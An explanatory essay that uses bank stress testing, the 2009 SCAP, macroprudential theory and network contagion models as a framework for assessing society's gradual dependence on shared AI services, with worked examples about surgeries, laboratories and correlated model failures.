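# Macroprudential Stress Testing as a Model for Assessing Slow Systemic AI Risk

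## How financial stress tests work, and the AI risk they might be applied to

A financial stress test estimates the losses that a specified severe scenario, such as a deep recession, would cause a bank or a whole banking system, and compares those losses with what the banks could absorb. Central banks run these tests to find out whether banks could keep lending through very bad times. Supervisors, the officials who oversee banks, assume that the recession has arrived and work through its consequences, so the test does not produce a probability of crisis. The same approach might suit the risk that a society gradually comes to rely on AI so widely that it can no longer do without it, because the probability of that is hard to estimate.

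### Systemic risk and two aims of supervision

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops providing services society needs. For banks those services are mainly payments, safe deposits and credit. One bank can fail without much harm to any of them, provided that other banks take on its customers. The trouble starts when the others can't. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, name two ways this can happen: a common shock hits many firms at once, or one failure sets off a cascade of others. (Both economists work in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, and write in their own name.)

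Microprudential policy aims to keep each firm sound, while macroprudential policy aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable. A system can be unstable even if each bank in it is sound, and VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* calls the assumption otherwise a fallacy of composition. For example, a bank that sells bonds when their price falls makes itself safer, but if every bank sells at the same time, the price collapses and banks that had no trouble before are now in trouble.

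A stress test can serve both aims, as Bernanke (2013) explained in *Stress Testing Banks*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve. Supervisors can use a test to see whether each bank holds enough capital, and because every bank faces the same scenario, they can also see what one shock would do to all the large banks together.

### One bank, step by step

Bank capital is a source of funds that the bank does not have to repay, rather than a cash reserve. It is mainly money that shareholders have invested and profits they have left in the business. When a loan goes bad, the loss reduces the shareholders' stake first. Supervisors therefore measure resilience as the ratio of common equity (the most basic kind of shareholders' money) to risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one.

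A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million of loans and $100 million of common equity. For simplicity, every loan counts at full weight, so the bank's capital ratio is 10%.

Economists at the central bank begin by writing the scenario, here a two-year recession with unemployment above 10% and a steep fall in house prices. Next, staff estimate the share of each type of loan that borrowers would fail to repay. The loss rates in the table lie within the ranges that *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gave for the harsher scenario of the Federal Reserve's first big test. Staff then project the income the bank would still earn and set some of it aside for losses that would come after the two years.

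| Invented bank over the two-year scenario | $ million |
|---|---|
| Common equity at the start | 100 |
| Losses on mortgages (8% of 600) | −48 |
| Losses on business loans (6% of 300) | −18 |
| Losses on credit cards (19% of 100) | −19 |
| Income before loan losses | +50 |
| Addition to reserves for later losses | −5 |
| Common equity at the end | 60 |

Dividing $60 million by $1 billion gives a ratio of 6%. The last step is to compare that ratio with the hurdle, the level it must stay above. If the hurdle is 4.5%, the bank passes with $15 million to spare. If it had started with $80 million of equity, the same recession would have left it with $40 million, a ratio of 4%, which is $5 million short of the hurdle.

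Let E be the starting equity, L the losses, I the income, R the addition to reserves, W the risk-weighted assets and h the hurdle. The final ratio is (E − L + I − R) / W. If this ratio is below h, the shortfall is hW − (E − L + I − R). Real tests add taxes, dividends and trading losses to this core calculation. Because the shortfall is in dollars, like the losses, a supervisor can tell a bank exactly how much capital to raise.

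The American test of June 2026 assumed unemployment of 10%, an economy 4.6% smaller, house prices down 30% and share prices down 58% (Associated Press, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in this scenario and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. All of them stayed above the 4.5% minimum. On top of that minimum, each bank must hold a "stress capital buffer" of at least 2.5%, whose size depends partly on the bank's own test result (Federal Reserve, *Large Bank Capital Requirements*, 2026). A weak result can therefore cost shareholders money, because a bank with a higher requirement has less room to pay dividends or buy back shares.

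### The test of 2009

Stress testing earned its reputation in the spring of 2009. US unemployment had risen from 5% to 9% in a year, property and share prices had fallen sharply, and investors did not know how large the banks' remaining losses were. In February the federal bank regulators began the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, or SCAP, which Bernanke describes as the first supervisory stress test that US agencies had run on the largest banks at the same time.

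Every US-owned banking group with more than $100 billion of assets had to take part. There were 19 of them, and they held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. The Federal Reserve's design paper for *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes two scenarios. A baseline followed the average of three published sets of forecasts. In the "more adverse" scenario the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and barely grew in 2010, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% and then another 7%. The banks submitted their own projections in early March. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists then spent weeks challenging those projections against benchmarks of their own. (Bernanke later conceded that this first round was not fully independent, since supervisors had to start from the firms' own numbers.)

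The Federal Reserve published the results for each bank on 7 May. In the more adverse scenario, the 19 groups would lose $599.2 billion over two years. Their loan losses would reach 9.1%, above the worst two-year rate of the 1930s. At the end of 2010, each group needed at least 6% in Tier 1 capital, a broad measure that includes preferred shares, and 4% in common equity alone. Nearly every group met the Tier 1 requirement. Ten fell short on common equity, by a total of $185 billion measured from the end of 2008. Asset sales, conversions of preferred shares and better-than-assumed earnings had already covered $110.4 billion of that. The ten groups still had to find $74.6 billion, which most accounts round to $75 billion.

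Bank of America had the largest gap. *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*, a Yale case study by Ross, Rhee and Metrick, reproduces the bank's results sheet, so we can try the simple formula on a real case. The bank had $74.5 billion of common equity, projected losses of $136.6 billion, $74.5 billion of other resources and $1,633.8 billion of risk-weighted assets. With a 4% hurdle, the formula gives a shortfall of about $53 billion, or about $40 billion after credit for $13.3 billion of losses the bank had already recognised when it bought other firms. The supervisors, who also allowed for taxes and preferred dividends, calculated a shortfall of $46.5 billion. The bank's actions since December reduced this to $33.9 billion.

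The ten groups had until November. By then, the Dallas Fed (2009) reported, their common equity had grown by more than $77 billion.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the test itself and how much from the public money behind it. The Treasury had promised in February to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. The terms were deliberately unattractive: preferred shares with a 9% dividend, convertible into common equity at a discount, with limits on executive pay and on payouts to shareholders. No bank applied. Nine of the ten groups met their targets from private sources, and the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, received public money through a separate programme for the car industry. Ross and colleagues note that the Treasury took the absence of applicants as a sign that the test had worked, but they leave open whether banks stayed away because they feared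 the cost and the stigma.

The Treasury's promise very probably mattered even though nobody drew on it. A published shortfall of $33.9 billion would have given creditors a reason to run if no one had committed to filling it. With the Treasury's backing, the bank was sure to have the money by November from one source or another. The promise also let supervisors be strict. Clark, who worked on the test at the Federal Reserve, recalled in an interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability (YPFS 2022) that officials did not know how the results would turn out or whether publishing them would calm anyone.

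Officials put more weight on disclosure. Some observers had warned that publishing the results might backfire, but the Federal Reserve (2010) concluded a year later that publication had been an important reason for the success, because outside analysts could check the findings. Both explanations can be right, and they are hard to separate because the government was also lending to banks and guaranteeing their debts at the time. Some of the restored confidence was in the government, though. The Yale study reports that in 2009 the rating agency Moody's raised its ratings on deposits and senior debt at the six largest US banks because it expected the government to support them.

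### Why regulators start from a scenario

Engineers usually assess the risk of a dangerous plant differently. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and follow each one through a tree of further failures, multiplying the probabilities along each branch. In an invented example, a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, the standby generators fail to start one time in 100, and operators then fail to restore cooling one time in 50. The product is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one accident in 100,000 years. Careful analysts add branches for common causes, such as a flood that disables the grid and the generators together. Every branch still needs a frequency that stays stable long enough for someone to estimate it.

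Financial crises meet neither condition. In *AI and financial stability*, a lecture to bank supervisors, Danielsson (2025) puts their frequency at one in 43 years, so a century of records from one country might contain two or three. The system also changes between crises, as banks invent new products and regulators block the route the last crisis took. According to Danielsson, the next crisis is similar in its fundamentals (too much debt, too little ready cash) but unique in its details.

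The deepest difficulty, which a longer record would not remove, is that participants' own reactions produce much of the damage. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, call a risk endogenous if shocks arise and grow inside the system, and exogenous if they arrive from outside. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000 and then stayed shut for more than 18 months. Walkers push a bridge slightly sideways with each step. If a thousand people step independently, these pushes should cancel out, and the probability that everyone falls into step is practically zero. The steps on the Millennium Bridge were not independent. When a gust moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their balance at once, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust harder. Danielsson and Shin conclude that, with enough people and a little wind,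 the probability of everyone falling into step is close to one. Later tests by the bridge's engineers put the critical number at 156 walkers. Up to that point each extra person added little movement, but ten more made the wobble grow sharply.

The stock market crash of October 1987 followed the same pattern. Many investors used portfolio insurance, a trading rule under which they sold shares as prices fell in order to cap their losses. About $100 billion followed formal programmes of this kind, only around 3% of the market's value. In the three trading days before the crash, prices fell by about 10%. The rules required $12 billion of sales, but investors had managed only $4 billion, so about $8 billion of forced selling remained when the market opened on Monday. The rule was sensible for any single investor. A statistician estimating the chance of a crash from past prices would have missed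 the danger, because it came from the number of investors following the rule. Danielsson and Shin say that the usual approach treats markets like roulette, in which the bets do not affect the wheel, but that markets in distress are closer to poker.

The Systemic Risk Centre, a research group at LSE, argues that crises have a great many possible triggers but few mechanisms that amplify them. This is a reason to focus more on how a system behaves under strain than on what might start the trouble. A stress test scenario can specify 10% unemployment without specifying its cause, and the supervisor can then check whether a bank would survive it.

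Supervisors still used probabilities to check that the 2009 "more adverse" scenario was severe but plausible. A footnote in that year's design paper puts the chance of conditions at least that bad at roughly 10% to 15%, based on forecasters' past errors and stated uncertainty. Supervisors did not need such estimates to calculate any bank's shortfall. If the estimates were wrong, the test would have been harsher or milder than intended, but its arithmetic would still have been correct.

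A bank that passes a stress test has shown only that it can withstand the scenario tested. The step-by-step method above also traces effects only from the recession to the bank, although a bank that cuts its lending to protect its ratio makes the recession worse. The basic test therefore mostly takes endogenous risk as given, in the form of a grim scenario, rather than modelling it. A hurdle can even add to this risk if firms sell assets to meet it. After the attacks of September 2001, British authorities suspended for several weeks a rule that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. The following summer, with markets falling again, the regulator loosened the rule to prevent forced sales by insurers trying to meet it.

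### Slow systemic AI risk and dependence on AI

Some AI risks fit the engineer's tree reasonably well. If a thief steals a model, or an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, an analyst can at least list the steps. Slow systemic AI risk is harm that accumulates through widespread adoption of AI, without any single triggering accident, so the tree has no starting point. Societal dependence on AI is the extent to which services people need could not be maintained if AI systems were withdrawn or became unreliable.

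Dependence on AI can grow so gradually that no particular date marks when it became a serious risk. A doctors' surgery, for example, might start using an AI service to write up consultations and draft referral letters. The service works well, so the doctors stop typing, nobody replaces two secretaries who retire, and the surgery sees five more patients a day. Most surgeries in the region do the same, many with the same supplier. Each decision is reasonable, and patients are better off. After four years, though, a month without the service would mean far fewer appointments across the region at once.

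Harm can also occur without any interruption, as in hiring. Suppose that employers across a city screen applicants with tools built on the same AI model, and that the model marks down people with gaps in their employment. When each employer used its own judgement, someone rejected by one firm might get an interview at the next, but now the same people are rejected everywhere. The software works as its makers intended, and no employer notices anything wrong. The gradual disempowerment argument, that people lose influence over institutions that no longer need their work, concerns this kind of harm on a much larger scale.

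Danielsson gives a reason to expect dependence on AI to grow whatever managers intend. People come to trust AI on simple tasks, then give it harder ones, until it becomes essential. He thinks promises such as always keeping a human in the loop are usually not credible when removing the human would save a lot of money. He also doubts that anyone could switch such systems off in a crisis, since other systems would by then need them to function. These are a lecturer's judgements about finance, made without measurements, but the incentive he describes would also exist in a doctor's surgery.

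### The premises of the analogy

A stress test of dependence on AI would start from a scenario, such as losing a widely used AI service for a month, estimate the harm, and compare it with what people and older systems could absorb. The comparison with banking holds only if five things are true. If either of the first two is false, there is less need for a system-wide test. If any of the others is false, a test may be needed but may not work.

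1. **Risk builds up unseen.** Before 2008 it did in finance. An LSE blog post on systemic risk points out that all outward signs then suggested stability, and that the appearance of safety encouraged people to take more risk. In the surgery, likewise, the years of growing dependence look like years of rising productivity.

2. **Exposures are shared.** A bank test covers many banks at once because one fall in house prices hits all of them. For AI the shared element would be a model or a supplier. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that when many AI agents run on one underlying model, adding more agents does not dilute the risk of a fault in that model. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, so it establishes how such a risk would behave and not how large it is today.

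3. **Harm can be measured.** Every line in the invented bank's table is in dollars. Missed diagnoses, unfair rejections and lost skills are not, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into another. Without some common measure, or a separate hurdle for each kind of harm, nobody can say whether the system passed.

4. **A buffer exists.** Banks have equity. Nagaraj and Lee argue that harm done by AI agents has no equivalent, partly because safeguards are not interchangeable in the way dollars are, and partly because some harm is irreversible: no reserve can call back leaked medical records. The argument has less force against a scenario in which the AI merely stops. There the natural candidate is fallback capacity, the work that people and non-AI systems could take over at acceptable quality.

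5. **An authority can obtain data and require action.** In 2009 supervisors could demand detailed figures on each bank's loans, give a bank that fell short 30 days to submit a plan, and point to the Treasury if private investors refused to pay. By 2013 the Federal Reserve was collecting data on more than 350 million individual consumer loans. A test of dependence on AI would need somebody with the power to ask a surgery, a city's employers and their common supplier what they use and what they would do without it, and then to make them keep more in reserve than they would choose to pay for.

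## Two sources of systemic risk: build-up over time and shared exposure

Two of the premises above, that risk builds up unseen and that many organisations share the same exposure, come from a distinction central bankers drew several years before the 2008 crisis. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) separated how risk grows in the financial system over the years from how supervisors should treat different institutions at a single moment. Crockett was then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and use for meetings and research. His colleague's paper, *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003), named the two parts of this distinction the time dimension and the cross-sectional dimension.

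### Two dimensions and two tools

In the time dimension, risk grows during good years. Borrowers repay their loans, house prices rise, and banks lend more against houses that now seem worth more, which pushes prices up further. Crockett suggested that risk rises in the boom, while debts pile up, and materialises in the recession, whereas the usual view was that risk falls in a boom and rises in a recession. Nobody can predict when a boom will end, so he wanted banks to build up their defences while money was still easy to raise.

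This reasoning leads to the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of equity that authorities can require in a boom and release in a downturn. The invented bank that entered the recession with $80 million finished $5 million short. If its supervisor had made it add equity equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets during the good years, it would have started with $90 million, ended with $50 million, a ratio of 5%, and passed.

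Such tools have a mixed record. Spain required banks to set aside more in good years to cover future losses. Borio (2010), in *Implementing a macroprudential framework*, judged that this rule had made Spanish banks more resilient but had done little to slow the credit boom. In 2012 Spain needed European loans to rescue several of its banks, so the extra resilience was not enough.

The cross-sectional dimension concerns who holds which risks at one moment. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If all ten have lent against the same houses, it could be close to 5%. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see the same 5% in both cases.

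The tool here is a capital surcharge, which the largest and most interconnected banks must hold at all times because their failure would hurt more people. The surcharge addresses only part of the problem. Borio points out that small banks with similar loans can be "systemically important as a group", and that the largest American banks did not cause the banking turmoil of the Great Depression. In his 2003 paper, he also argued that most major crises came from exposures many banks shared, and that one failure causing another mattered much less.

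### The paradox of instability

Borio and Drehmann (2009), in *Towards an operational framework for financial stability*, call a financial system unstable if a shock of normal size is enough to cause a crisis. By that definition, a system can be unstable for years while nothing goes wrong. They also describe a "paradox of instability", in which a system can look strongest when it is most fragile.

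For example, suppose a bank owns $1,000 million of bonds and owes $900 million, so its equity is 10% of its assets. Bond prices then rise by 10%. The bank now has $1,100 million of assets and $200 million of equity, a ratio of 18%, and looks almost twice as safe. It borrows and buys more bonds until the ratio is back to 10%, with $2,000 million of bonds and $1,800 million of debt. If prices then fall back to where they began, the bonds are worth $1,818 million and the bank has $18 million of equity left. If it had not borrowed more, it would still have its original $100 million. When many banks buy bonds in this way, their purchases help cause the price rise that makes them look safer.

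Many of the danger signs Borio lists, such as high asset prices and calm markets, therefore look like good news. This is also a problem for stress tests, because they start from banks' current accounts. If those accounts make the banks look healthier than they are, the projected losses will be too small. Borio and Drehmann warn that stress tests of a whole financial system can give policymakers false comfort, which Borio says they did before 2008. The American test of 2009 largely avoided this problem because the crisis had already begun and it was clear that house prices could fall.

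### The same dimensions in AI

Over time, reliable service leads organisations to drop their alternatives, as the doctors' surgery did when it stopped replacing its secretaries. Something like the paradox applies here too, because the longer the AI service runs without a fault, the less reason the surgery has to keep another way of working. An excellent record of reliability may therefore precede the most damaging outage. Part of the gain in the surgery's accounts is the two salaries it no longer pays, which used to fund its fallback.

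Different organisations share exposure because they use the same few AI models, which run on the computers of the same few cloud companies. Two hospitals that buy from different AI firms might both lose service if those firms relied on the same cloud company and it failed. Ordinary software has already caused this kind of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

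In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) match features of AI to five sources of systemic risk that economists already know. They wrote for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole. The five sources are common exposures, links between institutions, services that have no substitute, liquidity mismatch (owing money on demand while holding assets that are hard to sell quickly), and leverage (heavy debt that amplifies booms and busts). They list eleven features of today's AI and two that may appear later, and mark in a grid which sources each one creates or worsens. They mark the difficulty of monitoring AI against all five sources, and the small number of providers and the similarity of their models against four each.

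The grid records the authors' judgement and does not show how strong any link is. Some links draw on evidence, such as experiments on AI advice (Klingbeil et al., 2024) and on algorithms that make mistakes (Dietvorst et al., 2015). Even then, the evidence covers only one step of the argument.

| Proposed link | What the evidence shows | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| People trust AI too much, so they end up with the same exposures | Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed AI advice even against other information and their own interests | Enough institutions would follow the same advice to endanger the system |
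| People abandon AI after an error, which sets off a run | Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's | The loss of trust would spread to banks or markets |
| There are few providers, so AI services lack substitutes | One estimate gives ChatGPT over 60% of subscriptions to generative AI | Customers could not switch in time if a provider failed |
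| Firms use similar models, so they react alike | Four suppliers hold over half the market for financial risk-management systems | AI will make firms more alike than shared software and textbooks already do |
| AI acts fast, so it deepens market falls | High-speed trading has produced "flash crashes", from which prices soon recovered | AI will spread such crashes beyond high-speed traders |

None of this evidence measures AI's effect on the stability of a whole financial system. That effect would be hard to measure yet, since only 13% of EU companies outside finance reported using AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. Those figures count every company that uses AI, and the share that could no longer do without it may be much smaller.

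Cecchetti and colleagues argue that traditional stress tests would miss the risk from a flaw in a shared AI model. These tests trace contagion through a table of what banks owe one another, but such a flaw could bring down banks that owe each other nothing. In a shorter version of the report, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues expect that authorities can handle most AI risks in finance by adjusting existing tools, but say that concentrated providers and uniform models may require new ones.

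### Three hard cases

The two dimensions multiply each other's effect. Suppose a region has 100 surgeries of equal size, all using one AI supplier but able to do 95% of their work without it. If the supplier fails, the region loses 5% of its appointments. If the surgeries instead use ten equally popular suppliers with nothing in common, and each could do only half its work without AI, one supplier's failure halves the appointments at ten surgeries, and the region again loses 5%. But if all 100 surgeries use one supplier and could do only half their work without it, the region loses 50%. The regional loss is the share of surgeries hit multiplied by the share of work each one loses, so a supervisor who tracked only one of the two could be badly misled.

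A society that relies little on AI can therefore tolerate having a single supplier, unless it uses AI for something vital, such as dispatching ambulances. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, raise this problem with the EU's AI Act, which identifies models with systemic risk mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. A small model that a power network or hospital relies on could fall far below the Act's computation threshold. Alternatives to AI are also easiest to protect while reliance is low, because people are still using them.

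A society that relies heavily on AI is protected against the failure of one supplier if it uses many dissimilar systems, and the remaining suppliers may be able to take over the failed supplier's customers. But it is hard to know whether the systems really are dissimilar. Hacker and colleagues distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the correlated failure of several, which can happen when developers train them on similar data or build them in similar ways. If five of the ten suppliers in the example had the same flaw, the region would lose 25% of its appointments instead of 5%. The shared weakness could also be legal. Cecchetti and colleagues mention that a court ruling on copyrighted training data could make a provider's service unusable. One ruling might apply to several providers. Suppliers that each look unimportant may therefore matter a great deal as a group, as the small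 American banks did in the 1930s.

The level of dependence on a system is a poor measure of risk on its own. Rich countries depend almost completely on electricity, and most people in them share a grid with millions of others, but hardly anyone wants to use less of it for that reason. Under Borio and Drehmann's definition for finance, a system that everyone depends on is unstable only if a normal-sized shock can cause a crisis. Power stations and lines often fail without causing a blackout, because grid operators keep spare capacity. Hospitals also have generators for when the power fails. The OECD found that in 2019, 24 of 27 countries had a national strategy for critical infrastructure and 25 had a lead institution to coordinate it. A strategy does not keep the power on, and a blackout of several weeks would still be a disaster. A better measure of risk would be the harm that a plausible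 failure causes despite spare capacity and backups.

AI failures may be harder to recover from and to notice than power failures. One power plant can substitute for another, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model may need months to switch to a different one. Power cuts are also obvious, and common enough for engineers to collect statistics on them. If a model starts to give slightly worse advice after an update, it may be a long time before anyone notices.

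### When there may be no normal level to return to

The main objection to applying the time dimension to AI is that credit moves in cycles, while dependence on a technology may rise once and stay high. Authorities are meant to raise the countercyclical buffer when lending is unusually high, which they often judge by the credit gap, a comparison of lending with its past trend. Few people expect electricity use to return to an earlier normal level, and the same could be true of dependence on AI.

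A measure based on past levels would then stop detecting dependence that had stayed high for long enough. Suppose the share of surgeries that cannot work without AI rises by ten percentage points a year for eight years, from zero to 80%, and stays there. A supervisor compares each year's share with the average of the previous ten years. At the end of the rise the gap is 52 points, a strong warning. Ten years later the gap is zero, although the surgeries are just as dependent.

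The European grid gives the objection some support. One of its two possible future features is complete reliance on AI, to the point where people can no longer do the tasks themselves. Cecchetti and colleagues match this feature to all of their five sources of risk except leverage and its booms and busts, the source closest to the time dimension.

A defender of the analogy could reply that people in a boom usually think the change is permanent. Borio observed that, before many crises, the economy seemed to be on a "permanently higher expansion path". Borio and Drehmann add that the boom may begin with good news, such as a financial reform or an apparent rise in productivity. Enthusiasm for a useful technology could likewise lead people to take too much risk. This is a fair warning against complacency but gives no reason to expect that dependence on AI will reverse.

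Another difference is that, in Borio's account, the boom causes the bust, whereas growing dependence on AI makes an outage more harmful but, for the most part, not more likely. A partial exception is that success in some tasks may lead people to use AI for others in which nobody has tested it, as Cecchetti and colleagues expect, so that errors become more common as trust grows. They do not measure how often this happens.

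The objection seems right about a buffer that rises and falls with the cycle, and about any indicator that defines danger as a departure from trend. The rest of the time dimension still applies. The surgery still loses its alternatives gradually while things are going well, and keeping people in practice is probably still cheaper than retraining them during an outage. But the requirement to hold a fallback would have to be permanent, like the surcharge on the largest banks. Authorities would also need an absolute standard for the fallback's size, such as the number of appointments a region must be able to keep without AI, because past levels of dependence would be little help in setting one.

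## Measuring how a failure spreads through a network

The surgeries in the earlier examples use the AI service themselves, but a clinic that uses no AI could still lose appointments if the laboratory that analyses its samples relied on an AI service that failed. A stress test would therefore need to follow a failure from one organisation to the next. Banks lend heavily to one another, so when one misses a payment, another loses money, and economists have methods for tracing how these losses spread.

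### Following missed payments

Eisenberg and Noe published the standard method in 2001. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million, B owes bank C $10 million, and A can pay only $4 million. If B has $3 million of its own, it pays C $7 million, and C loses $3 million. If B has $8 million of its own, it pays C in full and the contagion stops.

*Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) lists the three principles behind this calculation. No bank pays out more than it has, creditors come before shareholders, and a bank that cannot pay everyone gives each creditor the same fraction of its claim. Each bank therefore pays everything it owes or everything it has, whichever is less. In symbols, bank *i* pays

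p_i = min(d_i, o_i + Σ_j a_ji p_j)

where d_i is its total debt, o_i is the money it has from outside the network, and a_ji is the share of bank *j*'s payments that goes to bank *i*. For B with $3 million, this is min(10, 3 + 4) = 7.

The calculation gets harder when debts run in a circle, because what each bank can pay then depends partly on what it pays the others. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. To find it, we assume that every bank pays in full, work out which banks would fall short, reduce their payments, and repeat until the payments stop changing.

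In their survey of this research, *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young (2016) work through an example with four banks. Households owe one bank 160 but pay only 40. Another bank owes it 100, so it seems to have 140 for its creditors, which is not enough to pay them in full. Its default causes the other three banks to default in turn, including the one that owes it 100, which can now pay at most 91.5. The first bank therefore has less than 140, and the calculation has to be repeated. It ends with all four banks in default.

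The four banks' combined equity absorbs 34 of the households' missing 120 and is wiped out, while depositors and other outside creditors bear the other 86. In this model, the links between banks change who bears the loss but not its total, although real bankruptcies add legal costs and delays.

Central banks and regulators have applied the Eisenberg-Noe model to their own banking systems, according to *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (2017). The results depend heavily on how much each bank owes each of the others, and even regulators with access to confidential records often have only part of that data.

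The model also assumes that C loses nothing as long as B can pay. In practice, a loan to a weakened bank is worth less even before any default. DebtRank, a measure that Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, is meant to capture this. Suppose C has equity of $20 million and has lent $10 million to B. If B loses 40% of its own equity, DebtRank assumes that C loses 40% of the loan, or $4 million, which is a fifth of C's equity. C's lenders then take losses by the same rule, and each bank passes on its distress only once, so that losses do not circulate forever. A bank's DebtRank is the share of the network's total value that its distress would put at risk. The proportional rule is a strong assumption, though, since a bank that has lost 40% of its equity may still be almost certain to repay its debts.

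### Dense networks and falling dominoes

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed that dense networks absorb small shocks and spread large ones, so whether a bank is safer spreading its lending over many others depends on the size of the shock. For example, suppose bank A fails, and four other banks have $3 million of equity each. If A borrowed equally from all four and cannot repay $8 million, each loses $2 million and survives. If A borrowed from only one of them, that bank fails. Now suppose A cannot repay $16 million. If it borrowed equally from all four, each loses $4 million and they all fail. If it borrowed from only one, the other three survive.

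Simulations by Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, described in Glasserman and Young's survey, support the same conclusion. As each bank borrowed from more of the others, the probability of a funding crisis first rose and then fell, but the crises that occurred became steadily more severe. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) call such systems "robust-yet-fragile" and warn that having survived large shocks does not reliably show that a system will survive the next one.

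Failures that spread from bank to bank in this way may not be the main danger. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, estimated how much the links between banks add to expected losses. As the 2013 version of the paper explains, they applied the same shocks to a network of banks and to a copy in which they had replaced every link with a safe asset of the same net value. The extra losses in the linked network were typically modest for a wide range of shocks. Links mattered most when the first bank to fail was large, had little equity for its size, and owed much of its debt to other banks.

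Common exposures and forced sales can do more damage than debts between institutions. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan institutions failed, at an estimated cost of $160 billion, although they had hardly lent to one another. They had all made fixed-rate mortgages before interest rates rose, and many had lent on property in the same region. In August 2007, some hedge funds needed cash quickly and sold shares, and trading programs at other funds began selling too. Losses spread among the funds for several days, although they did not owe each other money.

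A loss of confidence can also be expensive even if nobody defaults. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that actual defaults caused only about a third of the losses that firms attributed to the risk of a trading partner defaulting in the 2007–09 crisis, and that the rest came from falls in the market value of the firms' claims.

### Measures that rely on market prices

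Some economists look at how share prices move together instead of using the table of debts. Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR is the loss that the financial system would rarely exceed when a particular bank is in distress. SRISK is an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a long and severe fall in the stock market.

Neither measure has an obvious counterpart for dependence on AI. Most surgeries and public hospitals have no share price. AI suppliers may have one, but it reflects the profits investors expect, and a supplier may be worth more because its customers cannot leave. Its price could therefore rise as dependence became more dangerous. Missed diagnoses during an outage would affect the price only if the supplier had to compensate patients or lost business. A test of dependence on AI would have to go back to tracing who relies on whom.

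### From debts to services

Engineers have a model for this. Haimes and Jiang (2001) adapted Leontief's input-output economics, which describes how industries buy from one another, to study failures of infrastructure. The mathematics is close to that of the clearing model: Glasserman and Young compare its repeated rounds of payments to solving a Leontief system step by step. The infrastructure version is

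q = Aq + c

where *q* lists the fraction of normal output that each organisation loses, and *c* lists the losses that the original failure causes directly. *A* is now a table of dependencies rather than a bank. Each entry gives the fraction of its output that one organisation would lose if another stopped completely.

Suppose an AI provider fails completely. A laboratory relies on the provider for 0.6 of its output, and a clinic relies on the laboratory for 0.5 of its own. The laboratory loses 0.6 of its output, and the clinic loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, although it uses no AI. If the clinic also relied directly on the provider for another 0.2, it would lose 0.5 in total. The model can also include circular dependence. If the clinic has no direct link to the provider but the laboratory relies on the clinic for 0.2 of its output, perhaps because clinic staff collect the samples, the losses settle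 at 0.67 for the laboratory and 0.33 for the clinic.

In the basic chain, the loss shrinks from 1 to 0.6 to 0.3. Long chains are therefore a serious worry mainly when organisations at each step can do little without the one before. This is some reason for a test to begin with the organisations that use a failed provider directly, and then look for the few links where dependence is almost complete.

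Services differ from debts in several ways that make the numbers in *A* harder to trust. In the four-bank example, the final losses added up to the missing payments. Losses from a service failure don't add up this way, since a provider might lose a week's fees while the clinic's patients lose far more.

Time also matters much more. A laboratory that loses its AI for an hour may catch up by the evening, but if the outage lasts a month, samples spoil and a long queue builds up. The dependence of 0.6 should vary with the length of the outage. It might be zero on the first day, 0.6 after a week, and 0.4 after three months, once the laboratory has hired and trained more staff.

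A laboratory's dependence on its provider also varies with the availability of substitutes. A dollar from any source can replace a missing dollar, but the laboratory needs someone who can analyse its samples. If it is the only one affected, it might send most of them to a competitor, and its true dependence would be well below 0.6. If every laboratory in the region uses the same provider, they will all look for spare capacity at once and find little. The right number for one laboratory therefore depends on how many others are in trouble, but the model uses a fixed number. The model also assumes that losses are proportional, whereas a clinic might manage quite well with half its usual test results and have to close with a quarter of them.

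Wrong output can spread without any outage. Suppose an update makes 10% of the AI's readings wrong while the laboratory keeps working at full speed. The laboratory's lost output is zero, so the model shows no problem. If technicians catch four in five of the errors, 2% of the results that reach the clinic are wrong. If the laboratory has stopped checking, 10% are wrong, and doctors treat patients based on those results. A test would need a second set of equations to track such errors, with entries for how many get past each organisation's checks.

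### When different models make the same mistake

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a common shock makes several organisations fail at once. In the equation q = Aq + c, a common-mode failure puts several losses into *c* at the start, whereas a cascade spreads losses through Aq. The clinic could protect itself against a cascade from laboratory B by signing up a second laboratory, but that would not help much if both laboratories used AI models with the same flaw.

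Comparing the answers of two models would catch most mistakes if their errors were independent, but none if they always made the same ones.

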